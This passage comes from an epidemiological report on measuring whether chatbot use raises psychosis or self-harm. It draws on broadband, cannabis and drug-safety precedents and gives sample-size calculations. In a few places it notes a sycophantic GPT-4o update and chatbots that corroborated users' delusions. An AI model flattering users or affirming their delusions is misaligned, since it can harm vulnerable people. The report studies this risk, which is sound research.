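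Results from other countries are mixed. In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022), the spread of fibre broadband in Spain increased hospital cases of self-harm and attempted suicide by 112% among girls aged 15 to 19, with no significant effect among boys. *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S* linked better access to a 9.3–16.5% increase in suicidal thoughts among adolescents. But *Fact of the Week* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, describes a study in which suicides fell as broadband reached more US counties. The effect of broadband may depend on people's age and what they do online, and the same could be true of chatbots.

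### Cannabis and psychosis in Denver

Legal cannabis is a closer parallel in one respect, because the feared harm is psychosis in young people. *Changes in psychosis-related emergency department and hospitalization rates among youth* (Joshi, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used health records from Denver Health, a large hospital network in Colorado. The records included 9,773 emergency visits and admissions with a psychosis diagnosis among people aged 10 to 29 between 2005 and 2020.

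The researchers tested two dates. In October 2009, the federal government told prosecutors not to pursue people who followed state law on medical cannabis. In November 2012, Colorado legalised recreational use for adults aged 21 and over. The table gives average monthly rates per 100,000 people, and the last column shows the difference between the previous two columns.

| Period | All psychosis visits | Also coded for cannabis use disorder | Not coded for it |
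|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2009 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| October 2009 to November 2012 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 24.6 |
| After November 2012 | 32.3 | 8.5 | 23.8 |

Psychosis visits were clearly more common after legalisation, and according to the paper's abstract, the findings suggest an increase. But the interrupted time series gives little reason to attribute the increase to legalisation. Visits were rising by 0.13 per 100,000 each month before legalisation and by 0.09 afterwards, a difference of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.21). The study doesn't show that legalisation was harmless either, because the interval includes an additional rise of 2.5 visits per 100,000 every year.

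The trend did change for visits that also had a cannabis code, from 0.02 a month to 0.11 (difference 0.09, interval 0.05 to 0.14). More young people may have become psychotic after using cannabis. But doctors may also have started asking about cannabis more often, or patients may have admitted to it more readily once it was legal. In the last column of the table, visits without a cannabis code fell slightly while visits with one more than doubled, which fits more frequent asking or admitting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that greater awareness could explain the rise in cannabis diagnoses, but doubt that it explains the overall rise in psychosis visits.

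The researchers had no comparison state and could not distinguish first episodes from repeat visits by the same patients. Their records came from a single health system, so a change in where young people went for care could have affected the counts.

A study that counted only psychosis visits with a chatbot mentioned in the notes would have the same problem as the Tennessee cases. Counting every psychosis visit avoids this, as long as doctors don't also become quicker to diagnose psychosis.

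### Five changes to chatbots

Broadband reached some towns years before others, but a new chatbot or model usually reaches most of the world within days. That leaves few places without it to use for comparison. The table lists five changes that researchers might still use.

| Change | Dates | People affected | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Spain or France | Short, and very early |
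| The sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025; rollback began on 28 April | ChatGPT users worldwide | None | Lasted only days |
| The retirement of GPT-4o | August 2025 for free users, 13 February 2026 for paying users | People who still used the model | Paying users, for the August change | Health records don't show who paid |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | Phased in by 25 November 2025 | Users under 18 | People aged 18 and 19 | Minors can switch products or lie about their age |
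| State limits on AI therapy | Nevada in July 2025, Illinois in August 2025 | Users of products sold as therapy | Neighbouring states | ChatGPT stays available |

Italy's block of ChatGPT is the closest of these changes to an experiment. It was sudden and applied only in Italy, and the publicity was about privacy, so doctors had no new reason to diagnose psychosis. Some Italians could have got round it with a VPN or switched to another chatbot. The bigger problem is that ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people can have depended on it emotionally. The block also lasted only four weeks, which would do little to reverse a harm that had taken months to build up.

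The April 2025 update affected far more people, but OpenAI started to reverse it after three days, and GPT-4o was still too agreeable afterwards. The update also came in the same month as ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI at first withheld from the European Union and the UK, so differences between countries might be due more to memory than to sycophancy. However, only paying subscribers had the memory feature at first. Morrin and colleagues want future monitoring to relate harms to model releases and updates, which will be difficult when several changes come so close together.

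OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time was in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but it reversed the decision within 24 hours after complaints from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, so researchers could in principle compare them with free users, who lost it for good. They would need OpenAI's account data linked to health records, and would have to allow for the many subscribers who also moved to GPT-5.

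The final retirement is less useful. OpenAI (2026) announced it two weeks in advance, so people had time to prepare, and kept the model available to software developers. Some users then built their own versions of it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The GPT-5.1 models were retired 26 days later, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, which leaves little time to observe the effect of the first change alone.

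Losing a chatbot can also be distressing in itself. If psychiatric emergencies had risen among GPT-4o's most attached users that February, the model might have been protecting them until then, or might have made them too dependent to cope without it. An analyst could not tell which from the number of visits.

Character.AI's change is probably the most promising. It was meant to be permanent, and health records contain patients' ages, so researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with people just over 18. *Minimum Legal Age of Nonmedical Cannabis Purchase Laws and Cannabis-Related Hospitalizations* (2025) made a similar comparison in Canada. Three and a half years after legalisation, cannabis-related hospital admissions among people too young to buy the drug had fallen by 34% relative to admissions among those old enough.

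Character.AI announced its change in late October 2025 and limited minors' chat time before the deadline, so the break was less sharp than Italy's. The announcement also followed news coverage of lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which may have led more parents to take 16-year-olds to a doctor while having less effect on the care of 19-year-olds. Teenagers who lost a companion on Character.AI could also switch to ChatGPT immediately, so if self-harm did not fall, Character.AI might have been harmless or its replacement might have been just as harmful.

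Comparisons between age groups also have to account for changes in insurance coverage. *Effects of ACA Expansion of Dependent Coverage on Hospital-Based Care* compared Americans aged 20 to 25 with those aged 27 to 29 after a law let young adults stay on their parents' insurance. Private insurers became 5.8 percentage points more likely to pay for the younger group's psychosis admissions, relative to the older group. This shift could look like a rise in psychosis in a private insurer's claims, even if psychosis had not become more common.

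The state laws have clear borders and start dates, and insurers know where their members live. But the laws don't cover ChatGPT, so finding no change in Illinois would reveal very little about chatbots in general.

### A harm spread thin

Because these methods compare whole populations, they include many people whom the change never affected. If a share p of the population uses a chatbot, and use multiplies their risk of an illness by RR, the rate in the whole population changes by a factor of:

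1 + p(RR − 1)

Suppose 5% of people use a chatbot heavily, and this raises their risk of a first psychotic episode by half. In a population of 100,000 with a normal risk of 30 per 100,000 a year, the 5,000 heavy users would have 2.25 episodes a year and the other 95,000 people would have 28.5. The total would be 30.75, only 2.5% above the normal 30. Ordinary variation in the regional total could easily hide an increase that small, even though a 50% rise in risk would alarm anyone who used the chatbot.

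The effect of GPT-4o's retirement would be smaller still. Even if everyone in a country used ChatGPT, and GPT-4o tripled the risk for the 0.1% who still chose it, removing the model would lower the national rate by only about 0.2%. Similarly, if the April 2025 update doubled the risk for a tenth of the population for four days, the total for a 30-day month would rise by only about 1.3%.

Dilution affected the broadband studies too. The Belgian estimate covers everyone who lived near an exchange, including people who never subscribed. If half of these residents had subscribed and only subscribers were affected, the 31% increase would mean a 62% increase among subscribers.

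Researchers can reduce dilution by choosing a group in which more people use chatbots. If 30% of young adults with a recent depression diagnosis confided in a chatbot, the same 50% rise in risk would increase the group's rate by 15%. Researchers can identify such a group from claims, even though claims don't show which members used a chatbot. But the group would be much smaller than the whole population, so there would be fewer episodes to count.

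Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to check results that look too dramatic. If psychosis admissions rose by 10% after a change that affected 1% of the population, those people's risk would have to be 1 + 0.10/0.01 = 11 times as high as before for the change to explain the rise. A change in how hospitals code psychosis would be a much more likely explanation.

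## How well has health data settled earlier suspicions of psychiatric harm?

Drug regulators have had to settle similar suspicions several times, with far better data than anyone has about chatbots. Four cases are especially relevant: varenicline, a pill for quitting smoking; antidepressants prescribed to young people; montelukast, an asthma drug; and the GLP-1 drugs now widely used for weight loss. In each case, people reported psychiatric harm, and researchers looked for it in health records and randomised trials.

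### Varenicline

Pfizer began selling varenicline, a drug to help people stop smoking, in the United States as Chantix in 2006. FDA soon received reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among people taking it. In 2009 it required a boxed warning, its most prominent type of warning, and ordered the makers of varenicline and bupropion, another drug for smokers, to test the drugs' psychiatric safety in a large trial. In 2011, Thomas Moore and colleagues calculated that the odds that a report described depression or suicidal behaviour were 8.4 times as high for reports about varenicline as for reports about nicotine replacement (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 10.4).

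Studies of British family doctors' records found nothing on that scale. They compared people prescribed varenicline with people prescribed nicotine products, who were also trying to quit smoking and so were likely to feel irritable and low too. In 2009, the year of the boxed warning, David Gunnell and colleagues reported on 80,660 patients. The hazard ratio for self-harm was 1.12 (0.67 to 1.88), a range that runs from a one-third reduction in risk to nearly a doubling. In 2013, Kyla Thomas and colleagues studied 119,546 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.52 to 1.49).

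The trial, called EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. Researchers randomly assigned 8,058 smokers to one of four treatments for 12 weeks and followed them for 12 more. About half had a psychiatric diagnosis. The table, based on figures from FDA (2016), shows the share of each group that had a clinically significant psychiatric problem.

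| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Nearly one in ten people with a psychiatric diagnosis had a problem while taking the placebo. Outside a trial, anyone who had such a problem while taking varenicline could reasonably have blamed the drug.

Varenicline may still have done some harm in this group. Its rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than the placebo's, and with about 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 5.4 points. The trial also accepted only patients whose illness was stable, according to *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*. FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 but kept a less prominent one. European regulators had already dropped theirs, according to *US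 drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban* (Perrone, 2016).

Whether bupropion appears to cause psychiatric harm depends on which problems researchers count. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, took more than 95% of its psychiatric data from the EAGLES trial, but concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric problems, while the trial did not. The review counted problems of any severity, whereas the trial's main analysis counted only moderate and severe ones, which may explain the difference. Insurance claims would also miss many of the mild problems.

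### Antidepressants in young people

In 1990, American psychiatrists described six patients who had developed intense suicidal thoughts after starting fluoxetine (Prozac). Reports linking such drugs to suicidal thoughts and behaviour later increased in the United States and Britain, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*, but the decisive evidence came from trials. The FDA pooled 24 trials involving about 4,600 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common with an antidepressant as with a placebo, at about 4% against 2% (risk ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). No participant died by suicide. The FDA announced a boxed warning in 2004, 14 years after the first case reports, and extended it to adults under 25 in 2007 (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020, *Antidepressant Prescribing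 and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*).

Health records could easily have missed this harm. In 2006, Gregory Simon and colleagues examined the records of 65,103 members of an American health plan who had started an antidepressant. Suicide attempts were most common in the month before the first prescription and declined afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the drugs look protective, because a crisis often leads to the prescription. Most of these patients were adults, so the study doesn't contradict the trials in young people. Chatbots could also look protective if people turn to them during a crisis.

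Researchers have mostly used claims to study what happened after the FDA's antidepressant warning, and they disagree. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* reports that antidepressant prescriptions fell by nearly 50% and depression diagnoses by almost 40%, with no increase in psychotherapy. *Duty to Warn*, which defends the warning, cites a study in which prescriptions for depressed young people were only 10% below the expected level by June 2007. It also cites studies in which newly diagnosed patients became more likely to receive psychotherapy, and antidepressant use returned to its previous level within five years.

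The estimates of 50% and 10% may conflict less than they seem to. If doctors diagnose 40% fewer young people with depression, total prescriptions could fall a lot even if diagnosed patients remain almost as likely to get a drug. A study limited to diagnosed patients would miss most of that change.

### A poor stand-in for suicide attempts

The fiercest dispute was over whether the warnings led to more suicide attempts. In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues used records from 11 American health plans to study about 2.5 million young people. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 21.7% above trend among adolescents (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 38.5%) and 33.7% above trend among young adults (26.9% to 40.4%). Deaths by suicide did not change.

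Lu and colleagues counted poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts because the claims often didn't show whether an injury was deliberate. Hospitals at the time recorded intent in a separate code, which many left blank. But the poisoning code also covered recreational overdoses of stimulants and left out acetaminophen overdoses. Earlier research cited in the study suggested that the code captured about 38% of suicide attempts, and that about 80% of the poisonings it recorded were attempts.

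Suppose 1,000 young people attempt suicide. The code finds 380 of them, plus 95 poisonings that were not attempts, for a total of 475. A rise of 21.7% would add about 103 cases. That could happen with no change in suicide attempts if the other poisonings roughly doubled.

Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael objected that the code was not a valid measure of suicide attempts and that more direct data showed no increase. But fewer prescriptions should have meant fewer antidepressant overdoses, so the rise still needs an explanation. The study is good evidence that prescribing fell, but much weaker evidence that suicide attempts rose.

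### Montelukast

FDA approved montelukast, sold as Singulair, in 1998. It first warned about possible psychiatric side effects in March 2008 and added them to the label's warnings in 2009, according to AAAAI's *Risk of psychiatric adverse events following exposure to montelukast* (2020). Reports of suspected psychiatric side effects increased around the time of the 2008 notices. For 2004 to 2018, *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events of Montelukast* found a reporting odds ratio of 21.5 for suicidal thoughts (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 22.9) and 8.2 for depression (7.8 to 8.7).

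By May 2019, FDA had identified 82 reports of suicide, most of them from relatives or social media. FDA (2020) considered 48 of these too incomplete to assess because they lacked details such as when the symptoms began or whether the person already had a psychiatric illness. Many of the other 34 included another factor that could have contributed to the suicide.

FDA then used Sentinel to compare 457,377 people starting montelukast with the same number of similar people starting inhaled steroids. *Risk of Psychiatric Adverse Events Among Montelukast Users* (2020) reports a hazard ratio of 0.92 for self-harm (0.69 to 1.21) and 1.06 for hospital admission with depression (0.90 to 1.24). Depression treated outside hospital was slightly less common with montelukast (0.91, 0.89 to 0.93). Two people in each group died by suicide, too few to compare. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between montelukast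 use and neuropsychiatric events* pooled 18 randomised trials and found no significant increase in neuropsychiatric events over placebo, but the most common event it counted was headache.

FDA required a boxed warning anyway in March 2020, 12 years after its first notice. It reasoned that many doctors and patients still didn't know about the possible risk, and that people with mild hay fever had many other medicines to choose from. The decision was sensible, because even a small and uncertain risk of suicide is hard to justify for a patient who could take an antihistamine instead.

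Later studies of self-harm have mostly agreed with the Sentinel result. A second Sentinel study of almost 1.5 million patients found a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08), according to Sentinel Initiative's *Singulair (Montelukast) & Intentional Self-Harm*. It used ICD-10 codes and found about twice the rate of self-harm as the first study, which used older codes. Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Self-Harm and the Use of Leukotriene Receptor Antagonists*, studied 2,900 British patients who had harmed themselves, comparing different periods for the same patient. Self-harm was less common while patients took montelukast or a similar drug alone than when they took no such drug and no inhaled steroid (rate ratio 0.68, 0.57 to 0.82). But it also seemed less common just before they started the drug (0.77, 0.58 to 1.01), when the drug could not have had an effect. Doctors may have avoided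 prescribing it to people who had recently harmed themselves.

In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the estimated risk from montelukast depends on the data used. They linked claims to health records for 109,076 patients and looked for any psychiatric or sleep problem. With claims alone, the hazard ratio for montelukast was 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11). It fell to 1.04 (1.01 to 1.06) when they added coded health records, and to 1.01 (1.00 to 1.03) when they also added clinical notes.

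Better adjustment for earlier illness may explain part of that fall. But the notes also added many mild symptoms to the outcome, raising the share of patients with at least one problem from 46.5% in claims alone to 67%. So many common problems could hide an effect on a rare, severe one. The study also shows that claims miss many cases. Self-harm or suicidal thoughts appeared in 3.9% of patients in claims and 8.9% with the notes included. Hallucinations did not appear as a separate symptom in the claims analysis, but the notes mentioned them in 3.2% of patients.

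Studies have produced conflicting results on whether the asthma drug montelukast causes psychiatric harm. In *Montelukast and Neuropsychiatric Events in Children with Asthma* (2019), 898 children who had gone to hospital for a psychiatric or neurological problem had nearly twice the odds of having been prescribed montelukast as other children with asthma (odds ratio 1.91, 1.15 to 3.18). *Psychiatric Adverse Effects of Montelukast*, a Danish study, found a hazard ratio of 1.28 (1.12 to 1.47) for hospital contacts at ages 18 to 29. Children taking montelukast may have had worse asthma than other children, and comparing them with children taking another asthma drug reduces that problem. A study of 74,291 children, described by ConsultantLive, did this and found no difference (0.99, 0.84 to 1.16).

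The choice of comparison group can't explain every positive result. Live Well News' *Montelukast linked to 40% higher ADHD risk, versus inhaled steroids* (2026) describes a study of 97,176 children that compared montelukast with another asthma treatment. The study found more diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with montelukast, but no difference in mood or anxiety disorders. Jaffe and colleagues also found a slightly higher overall risk at ages 6 to 11 (1.05, 1.01 to 1.09). Montelukast has been on the market for 28 years, and a large effect on self-harm now looks unlikely, but a smaller effect on young children's behaviour remains possible.

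### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (Wegovy) imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The versions sold for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the start, because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. In July 2023, Iceland's medicines agency reported cases of suicidal thoughts and self-injury (Hurtado, Robles and colleagues, 2024, *Association of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists with suicidal ideation and self-injury*). European regulators opened a review that month, prompted by about 150 reports (*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*), and FDA began its own. Reuters found 265 such reports in FDA's database since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. Neither number shows whether suicidal thoughts were unusually common among people taking the drugs.

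Researchers could compare GLP-1 drugs with other diabetes treatments, especially SGLT2 inhibitors. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* did so with national registers from Denmark and Sweden and found a hazard ratio for suicide of 1.25 (0.83 to 1.88). The interval includes an increase of up to 88%, but because suicide was rare, that would mean at most 16 more suicides per 100,000 people a year.

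The choice of comparison drug made a large difference in *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.57 to 1.52) against SGLT2 inhibitors, but 0.58 (0.37 to 0.91) against DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drugs. The lower ratio may reflect differences between GLP-1 and DPP-4 patients that the records don't capture, rather than a protective effect of GLP-1 drugs.

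FDA's Sentinel study compared 1,161,983 people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, and found no increase in self-harm. FDA's announcement gives no hazard ratio or confidence interval, so readers can't tell how small an increase the study could have detected. Everyone in the study had type 2 diabetes, which leaves out people who take GLP-1 drugs only to lose weight.

FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression or psychosis. Many of the trials had excluded people at high risk of suicide, so the finding is less reassuring for them. In January 2026, two and a half years after its review began, FDA (2026) asked companies to remove the suicide warning. Its latest decision on these drugs, in November, required a new warning about a rare eye condition that can cause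 permanent loss of vision.

### How often did the records get it right?

| Drug | Spontaneous reports | Record studies | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | Odds ratio 8.4 for depression or suicidal behaviour | Self-harm 0.88 (0.52–1.49) | No increase without a psychiatric diagnosis; perhaps a small one with it |
| Antidepressants, under 18 | Rising before the warning | Attempts peaked before treatment, mostly in adults | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour 1.95 (1.28–2.98) |
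| Montelukast | Odds ratio 21.5 for suicidal thoughts | Self-harm 0.96 (0.85–1.08) | No significant increase |
| GLP-1 drugs | 265 reports to FDA since 2010 | Suicide or attempts 0.93 (0.57–1.52) | No increase |

The reports about varenicline and montelukast greatly exaggerated the danger, if there was any, but those about antidepressants pointed to a real problem. A regulator could not have distinguished these cases using the reports alone, which is a good reason to take chatbot users' accounts seriously without treating them as proof.

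Studies of health records broadly agreed with trials of varenicline, montelukast and GLP-1 drugs. This agreement is only limited evidence that records can reveal harm, because both kinds of study found little or no increase, and poor data often produce that result even when a product is harmful. Suppose a drug doubles self-harm from 10 to 20 cases per 10,000 people, and hospitals wrongly code 10 accidents per 10,000 people in each group as self-harm. The measured ratio falls from 2 to 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. If the codes also miss half of the real cases, it falls to 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3.

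The antidepressant case is a harder test because the trials found clear harm, while the timing of suicide attempts in the records would have suggested a benefit. So these four histories give good reason to use health records to rule out a very large effect, but much less reason to trust a study that finds no harm, especially if insurance claims rarely record the harm in question, such as suicidal thoughts or the early symptoms of psychosis.

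### Warnings change the evidence

Most of the montelukast use in the first Sentinel study came after FDA's 2008 notices. Patients may have known to stop the drug as soon as they felt low, which would have made it look safer than it was for people unaware of the risk. Some may have stopped without seeing a doctor, and their claims would then show no sign of harm.

Warnings can also affect people they were not meant for. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese claims study, notes that earlier warnings abroad had changed prescribing in groups they did not target. A warning about chatbots and psychosis might lead lonely people with no sign of psychosis to stop using a chatbot that helps them. Those without a therapist may then have nobody to talk to.

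News coverage of chatbots and delusions has probably already made users, families and doctors more alert to the risk. A study that begins now will therefore measure the risk to people who have been warned, and it may find more diagnoses even if fewer people fall ill.

### What made the drug questions answerable

| Feature | In the drug studies | For a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Dated exposure | Pharmacy claims or prescriptions show when each patient started | Only the company or the user can supply the date |
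| Known dose | 1 mg of varenicline twice a day in EAGLES | Anything from a few minutes a month to hours every night |
| Fixed product | Montelukast has had the same active ingredient since 1998 | The model can change several times a year |
| Comparable alternative | Nicotine patches, inhaled steroids, SGLT2 inhibitors | Another chatbot, which may share the same harm |
| Large trials | 8,058 people in EAGLES; 107,910 in the pooled GLP-1 trials | 3,477 people in one pooled analysis of 18 trials |

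Even a large trial might not settle the question of psychosis. EAGLES had 8,058 participants, which was enough to study common problems such as agitation and low mood. But first episodes of psychosis usually occur at a rate of about 30 per 100,000 people a year, so we would expect only about one among the trial's participants in 24 weeks.

Unlike drug makers, chatbot companies can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a product at little cost. If users agreed to let researchers link their accounts to health records, such a test could be much larger than the EAGLES trial, although it could still miss a harm common to every version tested.

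Frequent model changes also leave little time for an investigation. The FDA needed 30 months to resolve the suspicion about GLP-1 drugs, even though the product was stable and the agency had two million patients' claims and 91 trials to draw on. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. A 30-month investigation that began on the day of GPT-4o's release would have ended nine months after the model's retirement. Its findings could still help developers design later models, but they would come too late to protect people who had used GPT-4o.

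## How large would a harm have to be before the data could show it?

Even if an investigation of GPT-4o had finished in time, it could have found nothing, because first episodes of psychosis are so uncommon that the study might have included too few to reveal a harm. Researchers can estimate in advance how many they need. In the hypothetical example below, 30% of people use a chatbot for emotional support, and non-users have 30 first episodes per 100,000 person-years, the rounded rate used earlier. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) The 30% is near the low end of the 25% to 50% range that Diel and colleagues cite from earlier surveys, some of which covered only people who already used chatbots.

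The number of events a study needs is:

D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [p(1 − p)(ln HR)²]

CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* traces this formula to a 1983 paper by Schoenfeld, and *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld’s sample size formula* (2026) describes it as still widely used. D is the total number of first episodes among users and non-users. The formula doesn't include the number of people in the study, because the evidence about a difference in risk comes mainly from those who fall ill.

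The two z terms depend on the error rates the researchers accept. A two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, makes z₁ 1.96. A power of 80%, which means the study would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five, makes z₂ 0.84. The share of people exposed is p, and p(1 − p) is largest when half of them are. HR is the hazard ratio, the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, and ln is the natural logarithm. As HR approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero, so D grows very quickly.

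For a hazard ratio of 1.5:

D = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [0.3 × 0.7 × (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 227

Non-users would have 30 episodes per 100,000 person-years and users 45, for a weighted average of 34.5. At that rate, observing 227 episodes would require about 660,000 person-years of data.

| Hazard ratio | First episodes needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 78 | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 227 | 660,000 |
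| 1.2 | 1,120 | 3.5 million |
| 1.1 | 4,100 | 13 million |

A large increase in risk for a few people can be nearly as hard to detect as a small increase for many. If 1% of people talked to a chatbot for hours every night and this tripled their risk, a study would need about 660 episodes and 2.1 million person-years to detect the increase.

Adjusting for confounding reduces power somewhat, so a study needs more episodes. Stata's manual page *stpower cox* describes an option that allows for this. If earlier illness and other recorded factors explained 20% of the variation in chatbot use, the study would need 227 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 284 episodes instead of 227. Studying young adults reduces the person-years needed, because they fall ill more often. In the two sets of primary care records compared in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, the rate between the ages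 of about 21 and 40 ranged from 39 to 96 per 100,000 person-years, depending on sex and dataset. At a rate of 60, researchers would need half as many person-years.

*Initiation of Antipsychotics During the First Year After First‐Episode Psychosis* covers 8,052 patients aged 16 to 45, and 62% of them received their first diagnosis as outpatients. To detect the same relative increase in first diagnoses, a study that counted only hospital admissions would therefore need about 2.6 times as many person-years as one that also counted outpatients. A study limited to schizophrenia (F20), the first diagnosis of 21% of these patients, would need nearly five times as many.

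### When the records miss most users

In the example so far, researchers know exactly who uses a chatbot. Suppose instead that health records identify only 5% of users and wrongly label 0.1% of non-users as users. In a population of 100,000, the records would identify 1,500 of the 30,000 users and mislabel 70 of the 70,000 non-users. The other 98,430 people would look like non-users, but 28,500 of them would be users.

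Because so many people in the comparison group are actually users, its rate rises to 34.3 per 100,000. The rate among people labelled as users is 44.3, so the ratio shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.29. The share of people who appear exposed also falls from 30% to 1.6%. Together, these changes raise the required study size to about 7,800 episodes, or 23 million person-years. If the records captured only about one user in 160, as estimated earlier from Danish notes, the study would need more than 300 million person-years.

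Drug researchers have a milder version of this problem. Health databases often miss medicines that people buy without a prescription, as *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* explains. In an example from *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*, half of the people take a drug that doubles their risk. If the claims don't record the drug for 20% of the people who take it, the measured risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.7.

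Asking patients directly would help a great deal, even if their answers were often wrong. The table keeps the true hazard ratio at 1.5.

| Users identified | Non-users wrongly labelled | Ratio in the data | First episodes needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.50 | 227 | 660,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.22 | 1,130 | 3.3 million |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.29 | 7,800 | 23 million |
| 5% | 1% | 1.17 | 14,700 | 43 million |

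A question that identified half of users and mislabelled a tenth of non-users as users would reduce the ratio to 1.22, compared with 1.29 for sparse clinical notes. But it would place 22% of people in the exposed group instead of 1.6%, so the study would need about a seventh as many episodes.

Poor recording of chatbot use can also exaggerate a harm if researchers compare regions instead of individuals. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains why. Suppose 20% of people use chatbots in one region and 40% in another, and use raises the risk of a first episode by half, from 30 to 45 per 100,000. The regions would have 33 and 36 first episodes per 100,000. But if records capture only 5% of users, use would appear to be about 1% and 2%. An analyst would see three more episodes per 100,000 for one more percentage point of use, and might conclude that chatbots multiply the risk by about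 11.

### An association from nothing

These calculations assume that the records are equally inaccurate for people who fall ill and people who stay well. In the simplest case, such errors make a real harm harder to find but are not expected to cause more false alarms, according to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*. Errors in clinical notes are a worse problem because they differ between the two groups, since clinicians are more likely to ask about chatbots when a patient is already psychotic.

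Suppose chatbots have no effect on psychosis. Among a million people followed for a year, 300 have a first psychotic episode, and 90 of them are chatbot users, the same 30% as in the whole population. Clinicians ask more questions after an episode, so they record chatbot use for 20% of those 90 users but only 5% of the users who stay well.

| | People | First episodes | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
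| Chatbot use recorded | 15,000 | 18 | 120 |
| No chatbot use recorded | 985,000 | 282 | 29 |

The data show a fourfold risk that doesn't exist. By the same formula, researchers would have an 80% chance of "finding" this false risk with about 260 episodes. They would need 7,800 to have the same chance of detecting a real increase of 50% in records that were equally poor for everyone. A study of clinical notes could therefore detect clinicians' note-taking habits with far fewer episodes than it would need to detect a real harm.

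Patients' memories can add to the bias. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, which concerns pesticide research, notes that ill people may be more likely than healthy people to recall an earlier exposure. Similarly, a patient who has just left a psychiatric ward has had more reason to think about what led up to the admission than someone who stayed well has had to think about the same period.

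*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* advises clinicians to ask patients about chatbots. This is reasonable for patient care but could widen the gap in recording. If psychiatrists follow the advice and family doctors don't, the records will increasingly link chatbots with psychosis whether or not chatbots cause it. Counting only chatbot use recorded before the illness would remove much of this bias, though some would remain if family doctors asked mainly patients who already seemed unwell.

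### Self-harm and suicide

Nonfatal self-harm is easier to study than suicide because it is much more common. *Reduce emergency department visits for nonfatal intentional self-harm injuries*, which tracks a US government health target, gives a rate of 148.2 visits per 100,000 people in 2021. CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* gives a rate of 14.4 suicide deaths per 100,000 in 2024. A study would need the same number of events for either outcome, but collecting them would take longer for suicide.

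| Outcome | Rate per 100,000 | Ratio 1.5, perfect records | Ratio 1.1, perfect records | Ratio 1.5, poor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm visit | 148 | 130,000 person-years | 2.7 million | 4.6 million |
| First psychotic episode | 30 | 660,000 | 13 million | 23 million |
| Suicide | 14.4 | 1.4 million | 28 million | 47 million |

"Poor records" again means records that capture 5% of users and mislabel 0.1% of non-users as users. The calculation uses national rates as the rates among non-users, although they include people who use chatbots. The self-harm rate counts visits, and one person may make several, so a study of first visits would need more person-years than the table shows.

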